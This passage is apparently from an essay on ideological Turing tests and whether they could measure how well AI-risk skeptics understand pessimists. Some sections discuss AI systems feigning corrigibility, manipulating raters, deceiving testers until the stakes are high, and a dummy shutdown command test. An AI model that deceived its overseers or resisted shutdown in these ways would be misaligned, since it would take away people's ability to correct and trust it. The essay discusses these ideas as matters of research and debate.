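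Differences between the tasks explain much of the apparent conflict between these findings and the party experiment. An impostor text only has to resemble one believable member of the other side. Someone who overestimates how much conservatives value authority can still write a convincing impostor text, because some conservatives do value it that much. The same overestimate counts as an error on a questionnaire, where answers are compared with an average. Yeomans also tested knowledge of the group as a whole, by asking for the most common arguments. A plausible argument that few opponents make would be a wrong answer to his question, but it could fool a reader who was looking for fakes.

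The two experiments also differed in scoring. Yeomans used an algorithm to compare the texts, and found that his human participants had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations. If he had relied only on their judgments, his impostors might have looked as successful as Mastroianni's. In both experiments, the imitations differed from the originals, but people mostly failed to notice.

Yeomans's finding that imitations were milder also helps to explain the high ratings in the British experiment, because mild statements are easy to agree with. A skeptic who wrote "We should be very careful with superintelligence" would get a 6 or a 7 from people who share Soares's views, even though the sentence leaves out his conclusion that companies must stop building it. Judges rating authenticity might wonder why a pessimist sounded so calm, but judging by the party experiment, many wouldn't.

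The topic probably matters as well. Experimental History suggests that either the issue or the format could explain why Yeomans's participants, who wrote lists of arguments instead of whole statements, did worse. The format can't be the full explanation, because Brand and colleagues also asked for separate arguments and got good imitations. ObamaCare may be a harder topic. People can explain why they are Democrats from everyday experience, but the case for or against a health insurance law involves mandates, subsidies and costs that many voters have never studied.

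Most people in the field could write a passable paragraph about machines that escape human control, but perhaps far fewer could explain why the two camps disagree about detecting deception or limiting a system's power. Yeomans's result on political sophistication suggests that expertise might not help with this harder task. If expertise mainly improves people's account of their own side, a senior researcher might do no better than a junior one at explaining the opposing view. But political sophistication among voters isn't the same as professional knowledge of AI, and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds among AI researchers.

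### What taking the test does to people

Most of these researchers used the test as a measurement, but Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) studied whether it could reduce hostility, in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*. Their 203 participants were students at an American university with opinions on divisive issues such as abortion law. The researchers randomly assigned each student to defend either their own position or the opposite one. In one series of sessions, 151 students prepared for 25 minutes and then debated for another 25 in an anonymous chat. In a later series, 52 students wrote an essay instead of debating.

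Each debate paired two students who agreed with each other. One defended their shared opinion while the other pretended to reject it. At least three other students then judged who was pretending and who had argued better. To earn the main bonus, a student had to win on both counts, which discouraged students from reciting facts without adopting the role.

Before the session, right after it and two to six weeks later, the students rated from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt toward people. Those who had written for the opposite side felt 0.45 standard deviations warmer right after the session, but this effect was gone at the follow-up. Those who had debated for the opposite side felt 0.26 standard deviations warmer right after the session and 0.37 warmer at the follow-up. Gamba and colleagues suggest that defending a position against live objections makes people engage with it more deeply, so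 the change lasts longer.

The data are too limited to establish this. Only 52 students wrote essays, and the estimate of the lasting effect in that group is compatible with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The debates and the essays also took place at different times, and the researchers didn't randomly assign students between them. Within the debates, students who argued the opposite side didn't warm significantly more than students who argued their own. The lasting improvement might therefore come from debating itself, or from hearing the other side's case, which students defending their own opinion also did. All the participants had agreed beforehand to discuss the issue, so the most hostile people may have been missing.

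Students' opinions on the issue itself moved more than their feelings did. Those who wrote for the opposite side shifted toward it by 0.91 standard deviations, and those who debated for it shifted by 0.61. At the follow-up, the shifts were still 0.73 and 0.50. An employer who wants both an ITT result and a p(doom) from each candidate should therefore ask for the p(doom) first, because a skeptic who has just spent an hour writing as a pessimist may report a higher one than he would have beforehand. AI researchers may not shift as much as students, since many have defended a position in public for years and have professional reasons not to change their minds.

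Success at the test made no reliable difference to these effects. Students whom the judges took for sincere believers didn't warm more toward their opponents than students who failed, and those who succeeded on both counts had moved slightly less on the issue immediately afterward. Preparing the case seems to matter more than fooling the judges, so a company that wants its skeptics and pessimists to get along better could run the exercise without scores. It might have to make participation part of the job, because only an estimated 20 to 36 percent of the students, depending on the group, would have repeated the activity without compensation.

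### A test that nearly everyone passes

The biggest problem with using these tests to select job candidates is that ordinary people did so well in the experiments. If nearly everyone passes, an employer can at most exclude the few candidates who cannot describe the other side at all, and can't rank the rest. Nearly everyone passed Raelifin's vegetarian test. In the party experiment, people recruited online made one short attempt, and their average fake statement was as convincing as the average genuine one.

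Counting how many judges each writer fooled doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Some of Mastroianni's writers convinced more readers than others, but he found almost nothing about them that explained the difference, and much of it may have been luck. With a small panel, two equally capable candidates could end up at opposite ends of a shortlist. If each would fool 60 percent of all possible judges, each has about a one-in-six chance of fooling four or fewer on a panel of ten, and about the same chance of fooling eight or more.

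The British results leave more room for ranking candidates, since between 29 and 46 percent of the imitations failed the relative criterion. But those rates are for individual arguments, and a candidate who passes on one of three arguments and fails on the other two may have had one harsh rater. The participants were also from the general public, and applicants to an AI lab would probably cluster closer to the top.

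A harder task might produce a wider spread of results. Experimental History suggests asking for 1,000 words instead of 100, or letting judges question the writers, but notes that either change could backfire, because real believers may struggle to write 1,000 convincing words about their own views and questioning may make everyone look suspicious. If genuine pessimists failed the harder test as often as skeptics posing as pessimists, it couldn't show which of two skeptics understood pessimists better.

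## Has anyone run such a test on AI risk?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full ITT on AI risk, with anonymous texts, judges who hold the view in question, baseline texts and a score. LessWrong keeps a list of its posts on ideological Turing tests, and none of the 12 titles in a copy from June 2026 indicates such a test. Checking the titles could miss one, because the title of a report from a 2023 meetup doesn't give the topic, and a test that a fellowship ran privately wouldn't be listed.

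At the LessOnline conference in Berkeley in June 2026, attendees took turns debating Liron Shapira, who thinks AI will probably drive humanity extinct. The audience voted on when to bring in the next challenger, according to Shapira's *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026). Shapira was defending his own view, though, and the votes didn't measure how well anyone understood the other side.

A few people have tried parts of an ITT, such as arguing an opponent's case or asking opponents to check a summary of their views. None of these attempts was blind, and nobody scored them.

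### Shapira argues as Hanson

Liron Shapira hosts the podcast Doom Debates. In July 2024 he debated Robin Hanson, an economist who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. Shapira put the chance of doom at about 50 percent and Hanson put it below 1 percent, as Shapira reported in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*. To prepare, Shapira argued Hanson's case against David Xu on the podcast, read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom, and listened to Hanson's interviews.

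In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira wrote that this exercise "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers". He explained that most of his guests have only a few beliefs about AI risk and work out the rest on the spot, so he can quickly learn to argue as they do. Hanson's beliefs, by contrast, support one another, and a question about one led to a study or another claim.

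Shapira's account of the debate shows how much an impostor would have to know about Hanson's views. Hanson thinks human-level AI could be a century away, because he judges progress by how fast machines take over human jobs. He credits human success more to culture, which accumulates and spreads innovations, than to individual intelligence, so he doubts that a single AI system could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. An impostor who assumed that skeptics always expect slow change would miss that Hanson also expects a future jump in economic growth, after which the economy would double every two months instead of every 15 years.

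Hanson's low probability of doom also depends on a calculation. As Shapira describes it, the doom scenario needs seven assumptions to all be true. If each has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 percent. Shapira objects that they aren't independent. For example, if an AI has already improved itself enormously and has goals that conflict with human values, attempts to monitor it are much more likely to have failed. If the first two assumptions each have a 50 percent chance, but the other five each rise to 90 percent once those two are true, the chance of all seven is about 15 percent. An impostor would need to know how Hanson answers this objection as well as the calculation.

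After the real debate, Shapira could compare his imitation with Hanson's actual answers, which most people who attempt an ITT on their own can't do. But he made the comparison himself and didn't list the answers he had missed, and Hanson doesn't appear to have published a verdict on the imitation. Shapira's admission is still believable, since he had no obvious reason to understate his success.

Shapira also thought the debate had identified the two main cruxes: whether a single mind can become vastly better than humans at achieving goals, and whether economic data, such as the rate at which AI replaces workers, would give enough warning of danger. It would matter whether Hanson accepted these cruxes, since Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the ones Alexander had attributed to them.

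Shapira prepared more thoroughly than most job candidates would, and he still fell short by his own standard. But he was trying to predict one man's answers. A candidate who had to pass as a generic skeptic would find it easier, because judges would accept a wider range of answers.

### Davis writes both sides

Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong, has published a series of fictional dialogues between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia. In the first, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, Simplicia shows Doomimir an exchange in which the language model GPT-4 agrees to let its user shut it down and adjust its goals. She considers this a sign of progress toward corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Doomimir replies that the model is only playing a role. He asks her to imagine an alien whose captors force her to act in a play. The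 alien could learn her lines perfectly, but no one could tell from them what she would do if she became much more intelligent. Simplicia answers that the alien had her own goals before she learned the part, whereas a language model is just a curve fitted to data.

Simplicia and Doomimir continue their debate in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. Simplicia points out that a small neural network can learn clock arithmetic (in which 10 plus 8 makes 6) from some of the possible sums and then get the others right. She asks why a network couldn't learn good behavior from examples in the same way. Doomimir replies that goodness, unlike arithmetic, doesn't have one consistent solution. He adds that human raters make mistakes, so training rewards an AI for working out what they will approve of instead of for being good. Simplicia counters that a network can learn to read handwritten digits even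 when its training data contain 20 unreliable labels for every correct one. But she acknowledges that this works only if the correct label remains more common than any particular wrong one, and Doomimir worries about raters who keep making the same mistake.

Davis wrote both parts, so at most one of them states a position he rejects, and a reader can't be sure which. The only judges were people who chose to comment. One wrote that *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* had not made the points they would have put first, and drafted their own dialogue, which argued that GPT-4's reply proved little because someone who wanted to shut down a model would press a button instead of asking its permission. They gave the optimist's lines to a character called Simon Strawman. Another reader then raised the same kind of objection to this version, complaining that Simon's position was too weak. This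 reader thought a stronger test would tell the model to shut itself down and give it a dummy shutdown command, without revealing that the command did nothing, to see whether the model would use it.

Readers with a more optimistic view of language models criticized Simplicia. She agrees with Doomimir that a superintelligence would eventually have a utility function (a consistent ranking of outcomes that it tries to maximize) and that it would probably stop being obedient before then. One commenter thought she "concedes too much", because models had become far more capable between GPT-2 and GPT-4 without showing any sign of acquiring goals. Another denied that having a utility function would make an AI disobedient. A commenter on a later dialogue, *The Standard Analogy*, thought Simplicia didn't seem to understand why her own evidence should make Doomimir less pessimistic.

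Many comments judged whether the characters were right rather than whether they represented their side accurately. For example, Doomimir argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would learn to manipulate the people who rate its plans, and one reader called this a "flatly invalid reasoning step". Even an invalid argument can be an accurate imitation of a pessimist, though, since real pessimists may well use it. An employer who asked a mixed panel to evaluate an impostor text would have the same problem, because some judges would mark down an accurate statement of a view they thought was wrong.

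### Conjecture and effective altruism

Alexandre Variengien got a better reception from the people he described. His attempt to pass an ITT, also on LessWrong's list, was a guess at the strategy of Conjecture, an AI safety company. He wrote it as an intern there in the summer of 2023. Members of Conjecture commented on a draft, and he published an edited version in February 2024 after positive feedback from the company.

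Variengien had heard that Conjecture was pursuing a technical program to build AI out of small reasoning steps that people can check. This didn't explain much of what he saw at the company, and he concluded that its broader aim was to change how people think about AI development. In his account, the leading AI companies have made it seem normal to build systems that nobody understands and add safety measures afterward, and Conjecture wants to show that this is only one possible future.

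This explains why Conjecture, which worries about AI catastrophe, would have doubts about outside groups that test new models for dangerous abilities. The tests might make AI slightly safer, but they could also make AI companies' approach look safe enough to continue. An impostor who knew only that Conjecture was worried about AI would probably say it welcomed the tests.

Conjecture's approval is better evidence than Shapira's assessment of himself, but Variengien had worked at Conjecture, and the comments on his draft may have corrected his mistakes. Conjecture is also on the pessimists' side, so Variengien's success shows that someone in AI safety could explain a particular group of pessimists, which would be harder for a skeptic outside the field.

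In November 2025, a blogger called Dentosal posted *EA ITT*, an attempt to pass as a supporter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and treats AI risk as a major cause. Dentosal spent about an hour writing questions and answering them as an effective altruist might. Some acquaintances called Dentosal the "anti-EA guy", and Dentosal admits in the post to not having read even the standard introductions to the movement. Nobody seems to have judged the answers.

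Only one question was directly about the danger from AI. The four-sentence answer calls AI the movement's top priority but never explains why it might be dangerous. A panel of pessimists could hardly judge from it whether the writer understood their view. Dentosal chose the questions and so could also avoid follow-ups. The post had no comments in the June 2026 copy of the list.

Both writers reported that the exercise changed some of their views. Variengien came to think technical work was much less important than he had believed. These changes are consistent with the shifts that Gamba and colleagues measured in students, though neither writer had a comparison group.

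### Corrections in the MIRI conversations

Some of the clearest evidence about AI researchers comes from people who weren't attempting an ITT. In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held a series of discussions about AI risk and published the logs. The last was between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, who had summarized an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo for his Alignment Newsletter. Shah had emailed both men to check that he hadn't misrepresented them. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, although he agreed that AI systems able to make far-reaching plans would be a major danger.

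Shah's summary of Yudkowsky's argument went roughly as follows:

1. Companies will keep improving AI until it reaches human-level general intelligence. Then either it destroys the world, or someone uses it to stop others from building an AI that would.
2. Either outcome requires an AI whose plans can change the world. The simplest way to get such plans is a system that predicts consequences and finds ways around obstacles.
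3. Developers select systems that do impressive things, but this does not constrain the systems' goals. Most goals would lead an AI to seek survival and power. So unless people find a way to constrain the goals, they should expect an existential catastrophe.
4. None of the methods anyone has suggested would prevent this.

Yudkowsky objected to the last sentence of the third step. He said that constraining goals was not his "ontology", or way of dividing up the problem, and that he didn't rule out large parts of the space of possible solutions. He suggested writing that "we should expect an existential catastrophe by default".

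Both versions predict disaster if nothing changes, but Shah's treats constraining the AI's goals as the only way to avoid it, while Yudkowsky's allows for others. A critic could therefore refute Shah's version, but not Yudkowsky's, by describing an AI that would be safe for some other reason. Shah also asked whether he should change the claim that selection doesn't constrain an AI's goals, since something like that claim seemed crucial to the argument.

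Many pessimists would probably have accepted Shah's sentence. Under Brand and colleagues' scoring, it could have earned a 6 or 7 from every judge except the man whose argument it described. A test on AI risk would therefore be much harder if candidates had to satisfy a particular author instead of a panel of people who broadly agree with him.

Shah also misjudged how strongly Yudkowsky disagreed with Ngo's suggestion that people might use limited AI systems to do better alignment research. Shah wrote that Yudkowsky found this "plausible, but seems unlikely". Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible", because any AI able to do such powerful work would already be dangerous. Shah had a reason to write "plausible". Yudkowsky had earlier called the idea one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles", though Shah left out that he had called it a miracle.

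Ngo had corrections too. He didn't want Shah to call the systems Ngo had in mind "narrow AI", because they included general systems that couldn't destroy the world. He also rejected the suggestion that people wouldn't use narrow AI to do things that could destroy the world, because he thought plenty of them would.

Yudkowsky could also misread an opponent. In a public exchange quoted in the log, Ngo had asked what successful predictions Yudkowsky's theory had made. Yudkowsky said Ngo's upbringing had taught him to expect such predictions from any powerful theory. Ngo replied that he wanted them for the same reason people ask each other to bet, to separate precise ideas from suggestive metaphors. He asked Yudkowsky to assume that he was making "a more interesting error than that". Yudkowsky had given a theory of why Ngo was mistaken instead of Ngo's actual reason. A pessimist who did this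 in an ITT would be easy to spot.

These specialists could consult the transcript of the debate they were discussing, so their mistakes suggest that expertise doesn't guarantee an accurate restatement. But a few corrections can't show how common such mistakes are. Without baseline texts, it is also unclear whether Yudkowsky would have corrected a summary by someone who agreed with him, such as Soares, just as often. If so, the corrections reflect his standards more than Shah's understanding.

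### Skeptics and pessimists compare forecasts

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, published the results of an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants included a skeptical group, mostly forecasters with outstanding records, and a concerned group of experts in the field. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's was 20 percent.

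The participants looked for cruxes among questions that would have an answer by 2030. Neither group moved much toward the other, and the questions they found explained little of the disagreement. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a median 30 percent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity in that time, including outcomes short of extinction, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. A pessimist who imitated these skeptics by dismissing any serious danger from AI would have misrepresented them.

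FRI also reported that the groups could summarize each other's arguments well, and treated this as moderate evidence that their disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. But participants did not have to write as members of the other group and try to fool its members, as they would in an ITT. That is harder than summarizing, because a summary can be accurate without sounding like a believer wrote it.

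If FRI was right about the summaries, two groups can understand each other fairly well and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 150. An employer could not tell from either estimate how well a participant understood the other side. But the participants had spent weeks on the disagreement, and the finding is about groups. It doesn't show which individuals could have explained the opposing view without help, which is what an employer would want to know about a candidate.

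## What does passing show about understanding?

According to LessWrong, passing an ITT is a sign that a person understands the opposing ideology "on a deep level". Brand and colleagues similarly present their British experiment as a measure of open-mindedness and perspective-taking, and *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* (Petrova, 2026) describes it as finding that people are generally quite good at understanding views they disagree with. But the raters in that experiment only rated how much they agreed with short arguments. They couldn't see how much the writers understood, and judges in any other version of the test can't either. A pass is evidence of deep understanding only if someone with a shallow understanding would probably have failed.

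### Four things a pass might reflect

A skeptic who passes as a pessimist could be relying on any of four abilities, and the test's format largely determines which he needs.

| Ability | What a skeptic who has it can do | Formats that call for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Use words such as "corrigibility" the way pessimists do | Any written test; a very short statement may need little else |
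| Common arguments | Explain why the opacity of language models worries pessimists | Lists of reasons, and essays on predictable questions |
| New questions | Work out what pessimists would say about an incident they haven't yet discussed | Unexpected questions and live debate |
| Appeal | See why an intelligent person finds the pessimists' case compelling | None directly; long questioning by experts comes closest |

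Writing the hundred-word statements in the American party experiment required knowing some vocabulary and a few well-known positions. The British experiment, Yeomans's study of ObamaCare and Libresco's first questions for atheists required knowing common arguments. Libresco's stranger questions in the second year required people to work out what an atheist would say. Knowing someone's arguments doesn't guarantee being able to do this. Shapira knew Hanson's arguments but couldn't fully anticipate his answers.

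The four abilities don't always come in this order. A former pessimist may remember vividly why the view appealed to him but know nothing about its latest arguments. Caplan expected the opposite problem, because he found his opponents' arguments easier to imitate than their emotions.

### Passing by recitation

Caplan's claim that passing is a symptom of objectivity and wisdom depends on impostors being unable to pass by rote. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2014 that they can, because an ideology, unlike intelligence, has a limited set of questions and answers to memorize. His example was Austrian economics, a free-market school that starts from the axiom that humans act. If someone asked why he should accept the axiom, Smith could paraphrase the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes the school, and reply that stating that humans act is itself an action, so anyone who denies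 it contradicts himself. Smith said this made no sense to him, but he thought an Austrian judge might well prefer his answer to that of a real believer who had studied the website less carefully.

Smith compared this trick to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them.

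One reply to Smith's objection was that it would count against every school exam. Mathematics professors deal with the problem by changing a familiar question enough that a memorized solution no longer works. Judges in an ITT could do the same by asking about new AI models and incidents, which keep raising questions that no website has answered yet. The objection is therefore strong against tests of vocabulary and common arguments, but much weaker against a test with unexpected questions.

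Another reply was that anyone who can produce all the right answers understands the ideology, because understanding is nothing more than that ability. Smith answered that an ideology is much easier to fake than a mind. He also imagined someone who passes an ITT and then says he never understood the view. If passing were the definition of understanding, his statement would have to be false, even if he were sincere. An employer who wants to know whether a candidate understands pessimists can't settle the matter by definition and would need to ask further questions.

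Smith also wondered what it could mean to understand a logically incoherent view. This is less difficult than it looks, because someone can know exactly which inconsistent beliefs a person holds and how he combines them. Suppose Shapira is right that Hanson's calculation wrongly treats its seven assumptions as independent. A good imitation of Hanson would still include the calculation with that error, because correcting it would misrepresent his reasoning.

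Smith's last complaint was that people who tell an opponent he couldn't pass an ITT are often insisting that he adopt their own terms and premises. This can happen in the AI debate too, where each camp has its own vocabulary. When Yudkowsky objected that Shah's summary didn't fit his "ontology", he was pointing out a real difference in meaning, but someone could make the same objection to avoid an awkward question.

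Adam Gurri defended the spirit of the exercise, and Smith accepted all his points, explaining that he tends to take such ideas literally. Smith also thought it would be very good if people studied their opponents in the hope of passing a hypothetical ITT. So the two disagreed little about the test as an aspiration, but Smith's objections still apply to using it as a measurement, as an employer would.

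### Fluency without the ability to contribute

The sociologist Harry Collins has taken a harder test than any of the political ones. In 1972 he began following the physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time), and he eventually discussed technical physics with them although he wasn't a physicist, according to Times Higher Education's *The imitation game*. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language that specialists use about their work. Specialists normally also have contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work, but Collins didn't.

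In 2005 Collins and Evans tested whether Collins could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. A specialist set seven questions about gravitational waves, and nine researchers in the field compared his answers with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that none of the nine identified him. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. Two people guessing at random would both pick him a quarter of the time, so he wasn't necessarily more convincing than the physicist.

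The organizers had made the test easier in some ways. Collins and Evans explain that they banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised Collins's PhD. They also edited the answers to remove obvious stylistic clues, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Most of these rules kept the judges from catching Collins on details that had nothing to do with understanding physics. The ban on mathematics is harder to justify, since physicists use it all the time.

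Collins later took a more elaborate test, with eight technical questions set by a professor at Cardiff University. *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* reports that his marks were close to those of gravitational-wave physicists and much better than those of other physicists and other sociologists. The lower marks of other physicists suggest that a general training in physics wasn't enough to do well. Collins also marked the answers, and his marking resembled that of the gravitational-wave physicists. But he was both the subject and the author of the study, and few people have spent as long with the group they were imitating.

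An argument in 2000 shows what Collins could do with this fluency. Barry Barish directed LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometers long. Collins, relying on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, claimed that the team needed to learn more about noise from its 40-meter prototype before spending $100 million on the full-sized machines. Barish replied that the prototype had already reached the required noise level and that making the detector a hundred times longer would provide the rest of the sensitivity, so no unknown source of noise could stop it.

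In his transcript, Collins pauses here and invites readers to work out what he said next. He had asked whether the prototype was "power-recycled", a configuration that the larger detector would need to get enough light, and it wasn't. He then asked whether the new configuration could add noise that didn't appear in Barish's figures. Barish agreed that it could, though he considered this a matter of hard work and not a fundamental problem. A reader could follow every step of Barish's case and still be unable to think of Collins's question. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of science often makes people feel they understand it when they don't, and one good summary of the pessimists' case may have the same effect.

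Collins was less successful when he tried to do the physicists' work. He once tried to use his knowledge to derive some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis, and got into another heated argument with them. He and Evans call the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided". Daniel Davies, in a Guardian comment piece quoted in the forum thread *Faking It*, asked whether Collins's understanding was really simulated, and whether physicists understand anything that he didn't. Collins and Evans would partly agree, since they argue that someone who learns a field only through conversation can make technical judgments as well as its practitioners, but can't learn the practice that way.

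A journalist who had spent years among AI safety researchers might therefore pass as one of them, even under questioning, without being able to train a model or design an experiment. An employer hiring for that work would still need to see the candidate do some of it. Fluency matters more in other jobs. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium of communication in peer review, review committees and interdisciplinary projects, where people have to judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Someone who reviews the safety case for a new model is often in that position.

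Failing such a test may be weaker evidence about someone's understanding than passing it. Collins passed after nearly a decade of deep immersion, and he and Evans accept that an imitation game may set an impossibly high standard for people who have done less fieldwork. They also note that most of their experiments compare the pass rates of groups, which "do not tell us about the capacities of individuals".

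### Seeing why a view is compelling

Collins was imitating people whose aims he had no reason to reject. A skeptic writing as a pessimist also has to make sense of a conclusion he considers wrong. The philosopher Michael Hannon calls this empathetic understanding. In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, he explains that understanding why a man voted for Donald Trump means identifying what the man found desirable about his goal and recognizing the goal as good from his point of view, which doesn't require agreeing with him.

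Hannon recommends the ITT as an imperfect check on whether someone has empathetic understanding. A Democrat who wrote that Republicans voted for Trump "because they are stupid" would fail, but this example shows only that the test can catch people who have no empathetic understanding. A Democrat who privately held the same opinion could leave it out, and many of the successful impostors in the party experiment may have done so.

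It may also be hard to grasp a view's appeal without feeling some of it. Hannon cites the philosopher Olivia Bailey, who argues that it is hard to keep taking another person's perspective without starting to see it as somewhat appropriate. The students in the experiment by Gamba and colleagues did move toward the positions they had defended. Bailey also warns against assuming that a view makes no sense because one can't imagine holding it. Hannon adds that people may be unable to imagine the outlook of someone whose life has been very different from theirs. In that case, a skeptic's failure might reflect his history more than a lack of effort or intelligence.

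One proposal would make the test so demanding that nobody could pass without taking the view seriously. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* adds four conditions to an ordinary ITT. The impostor must:

- avoid rhetorical tricks, such as leaving out relevant information;
- avoid making the other side look irrational;
- keep this up in very long debates with experts who question him closely;
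- do so against any argument that he would use for his real position.

The post claims that only someone with no knockdown argument against a view could pass such a test for it. Applied to AI risk, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose a skeptic passes as a pessimist although he has a knockdown argument against pessimism.
2. The experts may use that argument against him, and he has to answer it as a pessimist.
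3. If the argument really is decisive, no honest answer will make the pessimist look rational. The experts will notice this, so the skeptic fails, which contradicts the first step.
4. A skeptic who passes therefore has no such argument. He can still disagree because he starts from different priors, meaning different assumptions about what is likely before looking at the evidence.
5. But if he had a knockdown argument for his priors over the pessimist's, the experts could use that too, and he would fail for the same reason.

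So he can pass and remain a skeptic, but only if he accepts that pessimism is rational from some perspective he can't decisively refute.

A commenter granted that this was a decent argument for the claim as stated, but objected to what it implied about failing. Some people would give up their position if they heard all the evidence against it, and others keep theirs despite having no good answer to an objection. An impostor who knows the evidence or the objection can't make either position look rational, however well he understands it. He fails because of a flaw in the view, even though he may know exactly what the flaw is. The commenter pointed out that the original ITT was supposed to check only whether he understood the view.

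The objection seems right. It leaves the argument's logic intact, but it means that a candidate could fail an unlimited test because of a weakness in himself or in pessimism. Comparing him with real pessimists would help to show which. If they struggled with the same question, his trouble with it would no longer count against him, and under Caplan's rules, struggling as a believer does would even help him pass.

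The argument also relies on experts who can recognize a bad answer. Suppose a skeptic's decisive argument is that an AI that took instructions too literally would fail first in low-stakes uses. Answering as a pessimist, he could reply that a system able to deceive its testers would behave well until the stakes were high. Pessimists on the panel might accept this, while skeptics might call it an excuse that would fit any evidence. Because the two camps disagree about which arguments are decisive, it is unclear who could judge the answers.

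The proposal has another drawback for an employer. A skeptic who is nearly certain there will be no catastrophe because he believes he has refuted the pessimists couldn't pass if his refutation were sound, but a more doubtful colleague with the same knowledge of pessimism could. The result would then depend partly on how confident each was, which the employer could have learned by asking for their priors.

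### Understanding people and finding the truth

Even a perfect test of understanding would not show how useful that understanding is to a researcher. Two writers on LessWrong disagree about this. Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that people who disagree should generally try to pass each other's ITTs, and that steelmanning is only occasionally useful. He writes that what a person believes is a question of fact, and that replacing the belief with a better one makes it harder to notice and learn from mistakes. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

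Bensinger cares whether someone can correctly describe another person's beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can mimic that person's jargon or patterns of speech. Most ITTs measure both. Libresco's judges were swayed by a taste in webcomics, and Somin thought he had lost votes by being too polite. The test Collins took came closer to what Bensinger wants, because the answers were edited and the judges were told to judge the substance.

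Zack M. Davis, who wrote the dialogues between Simplicia and Doomimir, replied that Bensinger had it backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), he points out that an ITT measures how well someone can model another person's model of the world, whereas he usually wants to model the world itself. He admits that he couldn't pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception. He considers this a gap in his knowledge, but he has strong reasons to doubt both and too little time to study everything he doubts. He also doesn't want to require critics to pass his ITT first, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes.

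Davis argues that steelmanning comes naturally to anyone looking for the truth. If a criticism of his ideas is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he learns more by repairing it than by rebutting the original. Programmers often do this when they accept a colleague's suggested code change with edits of their own. But he thinks ITTs are useful when two people are talking past each other, or when someone has tried to improve an argument and made it worse.

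A commenter on Davis's post asked how anyone could steelman ideas without first understanding them. This is a fair objection to someone who claims to have improved an opponent's case. But a researcher can also build a good argument from a misunderstood one, as long as he doesn't credit it to the opponent. A commenter on Bensinger's post made the related point that someone replying to a philosophy paper mainly wants to know which of its conclusions are correct, and should notice if a bad argument is close to a good one, whatever the author thought.

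For a researcher who needs the true answer rather than the popular one, Davis has the stronger case. Judges in an ITT compare a text with what members of their camp believe, so an original argument may lose votes even if it is better than the usual ones. For example, one of Davis's readers proposed testing a model with a dummy shutdown command. This turned a weak argument into an experiment that could produce evidence, but it might have looked odd as an imitation of a typical optimist.

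A researcher can also be right without knowing every mistaken view in detail. If the skeptics are correct, he could reach their conclusion by studying how AI systems behave, without learning how Yudkowsky differs from other pessimists. He would do badly on an ITT even though his research might be excellent. This counts against Caplan's claim that passing is a symptom of wisdom, at least if wisdom includes being right about the subject.

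But researchers also read other people's arguments and decide which ones still need an answer, and Bensinger's advice matters when they do. A researcher who relied on Shah's first summary, for example, could have refuted it and wrongly believed that he had refuted Yudkowsky.

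## How would a test on AI risk be built and scored?

Suppose an AI company is hiring someone to review the safety case for its next model. The four applicants are all machine-learning researchers who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. The company wants to know how well each understands the pessimists whose objections the reviewer must answer. The design below is an illustration, with assumed numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

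### A worked design

The company first writes down the view that applicants must imitate: superintelligence would probably kill everyone, nobody is close to knowing how to prevent this, and companies must therefore stop trying to build it now. This is roughly Soares's position, though many safety researchers at AI companies would reject the demand to stop now. The company dates the statement and counts writers and judges as pessimists only if they endorse it on that date.

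Each applicant starts by giving his p(doom) and answering two prompts in his own voice. These come first so that writing as a pessimist can't influence them. He then answers five prompts as a pessimist, in about 400 words each. Four real pessimists answer the same five prompts as themselves to provide the baseline texts. They also answer two as skeptics. Two people from outside the field also write as pessimists, with no preparation beyond the instructions.

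| Writers | Write as | Texts each | Judges | Votes per writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 applicants (skeptics) | Pessimists | 5 | 20 pessimists | 40 |
| 4 pessimists | Themselves | 5 | 20 pessimists | 40 |
| 2 outsiders | Pessimists | 5 | 20 pessimists | 40 |
| 4 applicants (skeptics) | Themselves | 2 | 10 skeptics | 20 |
| 4 pessimists | Skeptics | 2 | 10 skeptics | 20 |

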